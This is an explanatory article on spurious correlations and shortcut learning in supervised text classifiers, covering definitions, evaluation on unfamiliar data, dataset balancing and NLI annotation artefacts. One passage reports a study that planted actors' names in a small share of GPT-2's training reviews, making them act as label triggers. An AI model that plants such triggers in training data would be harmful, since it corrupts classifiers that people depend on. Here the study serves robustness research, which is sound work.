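# Spurious correlations in text classifiers, and whether pretraining reduces them

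## Supervised text classification and testing on unfamiliar data

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Developers build most classifiers by supervised learning, in which they collect texts, have people label them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the text and the label that holds in those training examples but not in general, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the word "Spielberg", which goes with positive labels because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, but which expresses no opinion. A classifier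 that treats the name as evidence follows a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. The core feature is what the task is meant to be about, in this case the reviewer's opinion.

Since the late 2010s, developers have usually started from a model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Researchers disagree about how this pretraining affects classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. Some hold that it makes classifiers robust to new data. Others hold that it only helps classifiers learn from the rare training examples that contradict a shortcut, or that it changes which features they prefer.

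### Fitting a classifier to labelled text

A classifier works on numbers, so each text must first be converted into a list of them. The simplest list has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, giving the number of times that word occurs in the text. Logistic regression, the classifier that Wang and Culotta use to introduce the problem, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the label is "positive". Words with positive weights raise that probability, and words with negative weights lower it. A neural network has many layers of weights instead of one, but training either model means choosing its weights.

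To choose them, the developer needs a loss function, which gives each prediction a penalty. The usual one is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then selects the classifier f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its label:

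f_ERM = arg min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is ordinary training, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) treats it as the standard baseline for other methods. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that the formula does not separate core features from spurious ones. Training can give weight to any feature that lowers the average loss. When Wang and Culotta fitted their logistic regression to sentences from film reviews, both "spielberg" and "masterpiece" received strongly positive weights. The weight on "seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, was negative and larger in magnitude than the weight on "failure".

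Pretraining changes where this process starts. The makers of a language model take a large body of unlabelled text, hide some of the words (or cut the text off before the next one), and adjust the network's weights so that it gives the missing word a higher probability. This is called self-supervised pretraining because the text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. To build a classifier, a developer then adds a small set of task-specific weights and continues training on the labelled examples of one task, which is called fine-tuning. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, call the two stages together the pretrain-finetune paradigm. Fine-tuning is normally ERM again, on the same labelled examples and with the same formula. Some experimenters freeze the pretrained network and train only the added layer, which shows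 what the network's existing representation of the text makes easy to use.

Most of the evidence comes from four tasks. In sentiment classification, the classifier decides whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. In natural language inference (NLI), it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In toxicity detection, it identifies comments that are rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive people out of a discussion.

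### Why a held-out test can miss a shortcut

Developers test a classifier on examples that they kept out of training. Hupkes and colleagues recount that, for decades, developers commonly got these examples by splitting one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. Such a test is in-distribution (ID), meaning that its texts come from the same source and process as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses texts from a different source or process. Scores on ID tests rose very quickly after pretraining arrived. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later.

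A small invented dataset shows how little such a score can reveal. It contains 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and each names one of two directors, Adams or Brown. Adams appears in 475 of the 500 positive reviews, and Brown in 475 of the 500 negative ones. The director's name therefore agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and the other 50 reviews are counterexamples, also called minority examples. The rule "Adams means positive, Brown means negative" ignores every word of opinion, yet it is right on 95% of the training data. A random split carries the same pattern into the test set, apart from sampling noise, so the rule scores about 95% there too.

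A classifier that judged opinions properly but got one review in twenty wrong would also score 95%. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes. Either rule would produce a high score on images with the original layout, so that score could not be used to determine which rule the network had learned.

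The film reviews are a slightly easier case, because the held-out set does contain counterexamples and the name rule misclassifies all of them. But these errors are hard to see in the average, and only someone who already suspected the directors' names would think to sort the errors by director.

Average accuracy is almost useless for detecting reliance on rarer cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 24,862 film reviews after planting actors' names in about 0.3% of them, one actor for each sentiment. The classifier was right on 77% of test reviews with their original names. When the researchers swapped in the actor associated with the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. The planted names would appear in only about 0.3% of an ordinary held-out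 sample, so misclassifying all of those reviews would lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

The ID score also guides development. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses ID validation accuracy to choose training settings and when to stop training, because developers cannot realistically know in advance how their test data will differ. This is realistic, but selecting by ID accuracy may lead a developer to discard a classifier that relies on opinions in favour of one that relies on names.

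### Three ways in which new data can differ

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that ERM performs well when training and test data follow the same distribution but may fail badly when they do not. It adds that no model can cope with every conceivable change in distribution, so anyone claiming robustness has to say which change they mean. Three kinds of change matter for text classifiers.

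Test data may differ from the training data in topic or style. A classifier trained on film reviews may be applied to reviews of kitchen equipment, or one trained on newspaper prose to tweets. Researchers call each such collection a domain, though Hupkes and colleagues admit that the term has no precise definition. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, uses the term domain generalisation when none of the test domains occurs in training. One of its tasks is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by customers whose reviews were not in the training data. A classifier can perform worse on a new domain while its predictions remain near-certain. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector of machine-written text was trained on nine of the ten domains in a benchmark called MAGE. Whichever domain was left out, the detector performed much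 worse on it than on new text from the training domains. Yet 99.4% of its 10,000 predictions on the unfamiliar domains had a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95.

The groups can also stay the same while their proportions change, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. They write the data as a mixture, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of texts in group d and q_d is that group's share. Only the shares differ between training and use. For example, comments that mention Muslims might be a small part of a toxicity dataset and a large part of the traffic on a particular forum.

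The link between a feature and the label can also weaken or reverse. Wang and Culotta imagine that Spielberg makes a bad film: his name now appears in negative reviews, and the old weight misleads. People still agree about which reviews are positive. What has changed is how often the name accompanies a positive one. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this correlation shift and contrast it with diversity shift, in which new features appear or old ones vanish. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with p for the training data and q for the test data. For a feature with a few separate values, their definitions become:

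- diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over the values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets;
- correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over the values that occur in both.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. If Adams and Brown still appear in half the reviews each but the link between name and label falls from 95% to 5%, the correlation shift is 0.9 and the diversity shift is 0. If the names no longer predict the label, the correlation shift is 0.45. If two directors who weren't in the training data replace them, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

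These categories overlap. If a researcher sorts the film reviews into four groups by label and director, a change in the groups' shares can reverse the link between label and director, even if nothing changes within any group. Whether the researcher reports a changed mix or a reversed link therefore depends on how they defined the groups.

### Measuring accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

ID accuracy is the share of correct answers on an ID test, and OOD accuracy is the same share on an OOD test. The generalisation gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples, where the examples in a group have the same label and the same value of the spurious feature.

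The name rule scores 95% on an ID test, 50% on a test where the link between name and label is gone, and 5% on one where the link is reversed. It gets every counterexample wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% in all three tests. A second imaginary classifier, the blended one, uses both the name and the opinion. It is right on 98% of the reviews where the name agrees with the label and on 60% of the counterexamples. A third, the opinion-only classifier, ignores names and judges opinions rather poorly, so it is right on 75% of the reviews in every group. Each classifier's overall accuracy is q·a + (1 − q)·c, where q is the share of reviews in which the name agrees with the label, a is the accuracy on those reviews and c is the accuracy on counterexamples.

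| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, link gone | OOD accuracy, link reversed | Generalisation gap, link gone | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name rule | 95% | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 0% |
| Blended | 96.1% | 79% | 61.9% | 17.1 points | 60% |
| Opinion-only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 75% |

The blended classifier has much higher ID accuracy than the opinion-only one. It is still more accurate, 79% to 75%, when the names become uninformative, although its gap between ID and OOD accuracy is much larger. It is less accurate when the link between name and label reverses, and its worst-group accuracy is also lower. The two classifiers are equally accurate when the name agrees with the label in about 39% of the test reviews, and below that the opinion-only classifier is better. A small gap doesn't by itself make a classifier good, since guessing by coin toss has a gap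 of zero. Some researchers therefore use effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict.

Koh and colleagues note that the gap can also overstate how much the change of source hurts performance, because the new texts may be harder to classify. If they are full of sarcasm, for example, even a classifier trained on similar texts would score lower. A better comparison would train a second classifier on data from the new source and test both on the same new texts, but this requires many labelled examples. Where they can, Koh and colleagues instead mix some of the new data into the comparison model's training set.

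Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to choose the groups beforehand. For MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, researchers usually define them by the label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word; *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". According to the counts in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), 11,158 of the contradictions in the training data contain such a word (16%), but only 1,521 of the entailments do (2%). These entailments make up less than 1% of the 206,175 training examples. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), however, standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with a negation word, not on these entailments.

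Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can also rank training methods differently in real experiments. CivilComments, the toxicity dataset in WILDS, has groups defined by toxicity and by mentions of demographic identities. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared training methods on this dataset, and ERM had the highest average accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

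Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that penalises features whose link with the label varies between parts of the training data. They froze a small pretrained model, DistilBERT, and trained only a final layer, so their figures may not hold for full fine-tuning. In one test, the classifier predicted whether readers found a book review helpful. They added a token that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. On ID data, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 75.8%. When the token always indicated the wrong label, ERM scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%.

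Their results with actors' names in film reviews are less dramatic and harder to summarize in a single number. ERM outperformed IRM on ID accuracy (75.5% to 73.3%) and on a pooled OOD test (73.9% to 70.4%). The pooled test combined unmodified reviews with versions whose planted names agreed with the label and versions whose names contradicted it. On the contradicting versions alone, IRM outperformed ERM (67.1% to 57.4%).

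## What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a link between two things when neither causes the other. It may arise by chance or because a third thing affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of bright nights and large tides, which occur together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the sky would not change the tides, but the brightness of the night still predicts them fairly well. A correlation can therefore be non-causal and still hold in general.

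Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. They identified four other reasons researchers objected to a correlation: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not use it, or it could cause harm.

Four features of text show where the definitions disagree:

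- a director's name in film reviews, such as Adams, who appears mostly in positive ones;
- the word "not" in an NLI hypothesis, which often goes with the label "contradiction";
- word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, which often goes with "entailment";
- an identity word such as "Muslim" in online comments, which may go with "toxic" because people harass the group.

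*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. The link between identity words and harassment exists outside any dataset, whereas the link between "not" and contradiction comes largely from how paid annotators write hypotheses. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the latter link is absent from text produced under more natural conditions.

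### Changing the feature alone

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing classifiers, which is to change a part of the text that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as the director, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′ (and for all texts except a set with probability zero),

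f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

An invariant classifier gives "Adams's new film is brilliant" and "Brown's new film is brilliant" the same output. Requiring this makes sense only if both sentences have the same correct label, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst.

Wang and Culotta tried to estimate from data whether the label depends on a word. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. For each of the N sentences s that contain a word w, they found the sentence s* with the most similar context but without w. They then averaged the difference between the two labels, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative:

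τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

The positive fragment "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", which was also positive, so the pair contributed 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so that pair contributed 2.

These estimates are rough because a dataset may not contain a close match. Wang and Culotta therefore used them, along with measures of match quality, as inputs to a second classifier. They trained it on words that people had marked as spurious or genuine, so human judgement rather than the formula decided what counted as genuine. The classifier ranked words moderately well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

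On this causal view, the director's name is spurious because changing it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. An identity word is usually spurious too. For example, "My Muslim neighbour fixed my bike" is still harmless if "Christian" replaces "Muslim". But "I can't stand Muslims" becomes harmless if "Mondays" replaces "Muslims", so the analyst has to specify which replacements are allowed. When Z is a protected attribute such as race, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

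It is harder to say whether negation is spurious. After the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and deleting "not" changes the label. Yet Veitch and colleagues treat negation in MultiNLI as something that should not matter, because their Z stands for the writer's intention to use a negation word. Annotators were given a label and wrote each hypothesis to fit it. A writer who needed a contradiction could have written "The differential will shrink" instead, with the same label. Whether "not" is spurious therefore depends on whether one imagines editing the finished sentence or having the writer word the hypothesis differently to fit the same label.

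When researchers have no edited texts, how they can check for invariance also depends on whether the label or the text comes first. A film reviewer's opinion shapes the review, so the label comes first. An invariant classifier's output must then be independent of Z among texts with the same label, but it need not be independent overall. The opinion-only classifier from the invented film reviews ignores names and is right 75% of the time, yet it labels 72.5% of Adams's reviews positive and only 27.5% of Brown's, because Adams has more positive reviews. If the label is instead the number of readers who found a review helpful, the text comes first. In that case, if a shared cause links Z and the label, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of Z overall. A classifier can pass either check without being invariant.

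Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant classifier for the training data is also the best invariant classifier for new data in which only the non-causal link has changed. A classifier that isn't invariant may still do better. For example, enthusiastic customers may write more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A helpfulness classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore this extra detail, even if it predicts helpfulness in every dataset.

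### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define spurious correlations without a causal model. A competency problem is a task in which no single feature is informative about the label. If xᵢ is the presence of a word and there are k labels, then p(y | xᵢ) = 1/k for every word and every label. They argue that tasks which require language understanding should have this property, and therefore that every correlation between a single word and a label in these tasks is spurious.

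Gardner and colleagues count the correlation between the word "amazing" and positive film reviews as spurious. They accept that most reviews containing the word are positive, and that a developer who only wants accurate labels can use this. But "amazing" can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They argue that the correlation must be removed if the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how words combine.

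"Competency Problems" models biased data collection as a process of rejection. A person draws examples from a pool in which "amazing" appears equally often with positive and negative labels. Whenever "amazing" appears with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. The share of "amazing" examples that are positive then becomes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way makes the deviation from one half easier to detect but does not remove it.

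To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. Suppose a word occurs in 900 examples of a three-class task and 45% of them have the label "contradiction". Then p₀ is 1/3, the numerator is 0.117, the denominator is 0.0157, and z is about 7.4. If the word occurs in only 90 examples and the share is still 45%, the denominator rises to 0.0497 and z falls to about 2.3.

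Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, an NLI dataset with a vocabulary of 28,000 words. Testing that many words at the usual 1% significance level would flag hundreds by chance, so they divided the level by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z from 2.33 to about 5. The word with 900 occurrences easily exceeds this threshold and the one with 90 does not, although both occur with the label at the same rate. At a rate of 45%, a word needs about 400 occurrences to reach the threshold.

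A word can have a high z because it is strongly linked to a label or because it is common. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. But the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are very common and deviate only slightly from an even split across the three labels. A word with 100,000 occurrences would pass the threshold if 34.1% of them had the same label, compared with 33.3% under an even split. The test can show that a dataset departs from a competency problem, but z does not measure how much a classifier would gain from using the word.

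All four features can count as spurious under this definition. "Adams" appears in 500 reviews, 475 of them positive, which gives a z of about 20 when p₀ is 1/2. Word overlap is not a single word, but Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what to call a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. But the definition also makes "masterpiece" as spurious as "Adams", and "idiot" as spurious as "Muslim". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, restrict the claim to NLI and duplicate-question detection, where it is much less controversial. A reader should not be able to tell whether one sentence entails another just from knowing that "nobody" occurs in the pair.

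### Uninformative words and invariant classifiers

The causal and statistical definitions can conflict on whether a word is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence consists of a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious".

Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein models this by assigning a probability of (1 + α)/4 each to "pizza" with praise and "sushi" with criticism, and (1 − α)/4 each to the two opposite combinations. If α is 0.9, 95% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" therefore predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the opinion a sentence expresses.

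Now suppose that the following four phrases are equally common:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| was delicious | positive |
| wasn't delicious | negative |
| was disappointing | negative |
| wasn't disappointing | positive |

Each word occurs equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label on its own. But changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the label, so a classifier whose output stayed the same under these changes could do no better than guess.

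Whether a word is uninformative depends on the dataset, while invariance describes how a classifier responds to a change. The opinion-only classifier, for example, is invariant to names even though names are highly informative in its data. Uninformative words are also extremely rare. In Eisenstein's grammar, all three parts of the sentence are uninformative only if α is exactly 0 and exactly half of positive reviews and half of negative reviews contain negation. A larger grammar would have many more such conditions.

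Eisenstein therefore treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. He recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though the label does not depend on them. Such correlations are also likely to fail in new data, because reviewers' taste in food varies more between sources than the meaning of "delicious" does. This criterion works well for directors' names but does not single out negation, because "wasn't" and "delicious" both affect the label and can both predict it. Anyone who objects to a classifier's use of "wasn't" but not of "delicious" needs another reason, drawn from knowledge of the task.

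### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply such a reason by asking two questions about a feature. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. If Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label that an example would have with the feature set to xᵢ, then, with the rest of the text held fixed:

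- PN = p( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y )
- PS = p( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y )

Joshi and colleagues average the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) over the contexts in which they apply, and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that, taken strictly, this makes almost every feature spurious, since nearly any word can fail to determine the label in some context. In practice they call a feature spurious if its PS is low, and use PN to divide spurious features into irrelevant and necessary ones.

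A director's name has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of zero, so it is irrelevant to the label. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction, because removing it usually changes the label, but a low PS, because adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis often produces no contradiction. Its necessity also depends on the context. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the two still contradict each other after "not" is removed.

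Joshi and colleagues illustrate word overlap with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked" or "doctor" with "guard" makes the hypothesis neutral, and only changing "the actor" to "an actor" preserves the entailment. Overlap is therefore usually necessary for entailment, but it isn't sufficient, because "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from the premise and does not follow from it.

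They do not discuss identity words, but the same questions apply. Adding "Muslim" to a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic, so the word's probability of sufficiency (PS) is low. Its probability of necessity (PN) is low when a toxic comment mentions the group in passing and higher when the comment attacks the group.

| Feature | Spurious if the label does not depend on it? | Spurious if no simple feature may predict the label? | Necessity and sufficiency |
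|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | Yes | Yes | Irrelevant |
| "Not" in NLI | No if one edits the word; yes if one changes the writer's choice of wording | Yes | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Word overlap in NLI | Usually no | Yes, if overlap counts as a simple feature | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Identity word | Yes, if another group's name replaces it | Yes | Irrelevant in passing mentions, necessary in some attacks |

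Irrelevant and necessary features need different remedies. If directors' names are irrelevant, a developer can remove them or balance the data so that each name occurs equally often with each label, and the classifier loses nothing it needs to identify the opinion. But a classifier must detect "not" to do NLI. It also needs to learn how "not" combines with other words, and balancing can help only by giving more weight to rare combinations such as double negatives.

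Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model from 2019, on MultiNLI. They created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, then balanced the labels both among examples with the marks and among those without. When they trained on one group and tested on the other, accuracy was similar. When they did the same with high and low word overlap, the classifier trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. Overlap was not correlated with the label in the training data, but the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap entailments may depend on recognizing near-synonyms, while low-overlap ones may depend on facts such as northern Canada being cold. In another experiment, they erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the punctuation had little effect on accuracy, but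 erasing overlap lowered it sharply on the minority examples.

### The argument over balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the idea that a good dataset should have no correlations between words and labels. They argue that balancing single words is not enough, but that balancing everything goes too far.

Schwartz and Stanovsky use four training examples to show that balancing single words can leave spurious correlations. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so this is a competency problem. But a classifier can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" means positive, and then misclassify "not very good". A developer could balance pairs of words as well, but then every pair would have to occur equally often with both labels, and a classifier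 could learn nothing from these four examples. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words removes everything a classifier could learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing away such correlations is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions sometimes fail, as correlations do, but a reader without them would understand very little. Balancing them away would prevent a classifier from learning sensible defaults. They would rather add training texts that contain negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let classifiers decline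 to answer when the text does not contain enough information to decide. They gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". It chose "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the writer might equally have been disappointed.

They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. They also make an exception for social biases, because developers have good reason to stop a classifier from relying on stereotypes. The objection is therefore weak for identity words, but it has some force even for directors' names, since a reader who knows Spielberg's record could use that knowledge to interpret "Another Spielberg film, and exactly what you'd expect".

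A year later, Serrano and colleagues tested balancing on a large scale. They gave each training example a single weight, chosen so that, for every word that occurred at least 100 times, the examples containing it were spread as evenly as possible over the labels. The weights reduced the imbalance in three of four datasets. Yet RoBERTa-large classifiers trained on the reweighted data still showed strong evidence of bias, in that they were more accurate when a word occurred with its usual label than when it occurred with another. The reweighting had also strengthened the links between two-word sequences and labels. Serrano and colleagues concluded that changing the data alone cannot solve the problem, which supports Schwartz and Stanovsky's claim that correlations survive in combinations of words.

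This result does not rebut Gardner and colleagues' argument about testing, because a balanced test set can show whether a classifier reads words in context without removing any of the classifier's knowledge. The objection about lost knowledge applies mainly to balanced training data, which they also favoured, though they qualified this with "presumably".

### What it means to say that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation

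If "spurious" means that the label does not depend on the feature, the claim requires what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls an invariance test. A researcher changes only the director's name or the identity word and counts how often the prediction changes. Such changes are direct evidence that the classifier relies on the feature, provided that the edit preserves the correct label.

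The same test would be misleading for "not" or word overlap, because a good classifier should change its answer when the label changes. Joshi and colleagues argue that reliance on a necessary feature is a fault only if the classifier ignores the other words that matter. A researcher can check for this by keeping the feature and varying the label, for instance by testing pairs with high overlap and no entailment. But the new pairs may be difficult for other reasons. A RoBERTa-large classifier trained on MultiNLI got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MultiNLI itself and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a challenge set (test examples built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer). HANS uses passives and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliar grammar could account for part of the difference.

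Under the competency definition, any influence of a single word on the prediction counts as reliance. Gardner and colleagues tested for this by running a classifier trained on SNLI on one-word inputs. On average, the classifier gave "contradiction" a probability 12.5 percentage points higher for words with a strong statistical link to that label than for words with a weak link. They caution that such inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the classifier treats the words in context. A classifier that favours "contradiction" when given only "nobody" might still classify full sentences correctly.

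If "spurious" instead means that a correlation fails to generalise, a claim that a correlation is spurious has to specify the new data, as does a claim of robustness. The name rule works on data where Adams's films are still the better ones but fails where they have become the worse ones, even though the classifier uses the name in the same way on both.

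## How experiments show that classifiers use shortcuts

### Classifying a hypothesis without its premise

NLI labels describe the relation between two sentences, so a classifier that is given only the hypothesis, called a partial-input baseline, should do no better than chance. If it does better, the hypotheses must contain cues to the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, built such a baseline with fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and two-word sequences. It classified 67.0% of SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% on texts from the same genres as the training data (against 35.4% for the most common label) and 52.3% on texts from other genres (against 35.2%). The score barely fell in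 new genres, so the cues probably came from how people wrote the hypotheses rather than from the subject matter.

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses in both datasets. A worker received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. People who do this many times develop habits. For entailments, they often made the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". They also seem to have deleted words from the premise, since 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For neutral hypotheses, they added something plausible that the premise did not mention. For example, one worker wrote that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing so "to help provide for her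 family". For contradictions, they used negation or an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. The word "cat" also became a cue for contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

The crowd workers' habits also affected the length of the hypotheses they wrote. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailments have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers' instructions started some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the sample neutral sentence.

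To find the most telling words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

A word that is equally common with every label has a PMI of 0. If there are three equally common labels and a word occurs with only one, its PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count to keep very rare words from dominating the ranking. Even the top-ranked words were not very frequent, which suggests that the 67% came from many different habits rather than a handful of words.

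The problem remains when language models replace the crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to three models from 2023 and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each set and on a matching part of SNLI. The classifiers were BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, and naive Bayes, which only considers which words occur.

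| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only BERT | Hypothesis-only naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 72% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% |
| Llama-2 70B | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it generated for the training set. Some patterns in its hypotheses also appeared in those written by crowdworkers. A BERT classifier trained only on the crowdworkers' hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of new ones by crowdworkers. Bad labels do not explain this result, because Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. However, they did not filter the generated text, and newer models have since replaced the three models tested, so the percentages may not hold for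 data generated more carefully today.

### Whether a classifier with the full input uses the cues

A high score from hypotheses alone shows that a dataset contains cues, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier uses them when it also sees the premise. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They tested three leading NLI models from before BERT on both. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the MultiNLI test set whose genres also appear in the training data, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on these cues.

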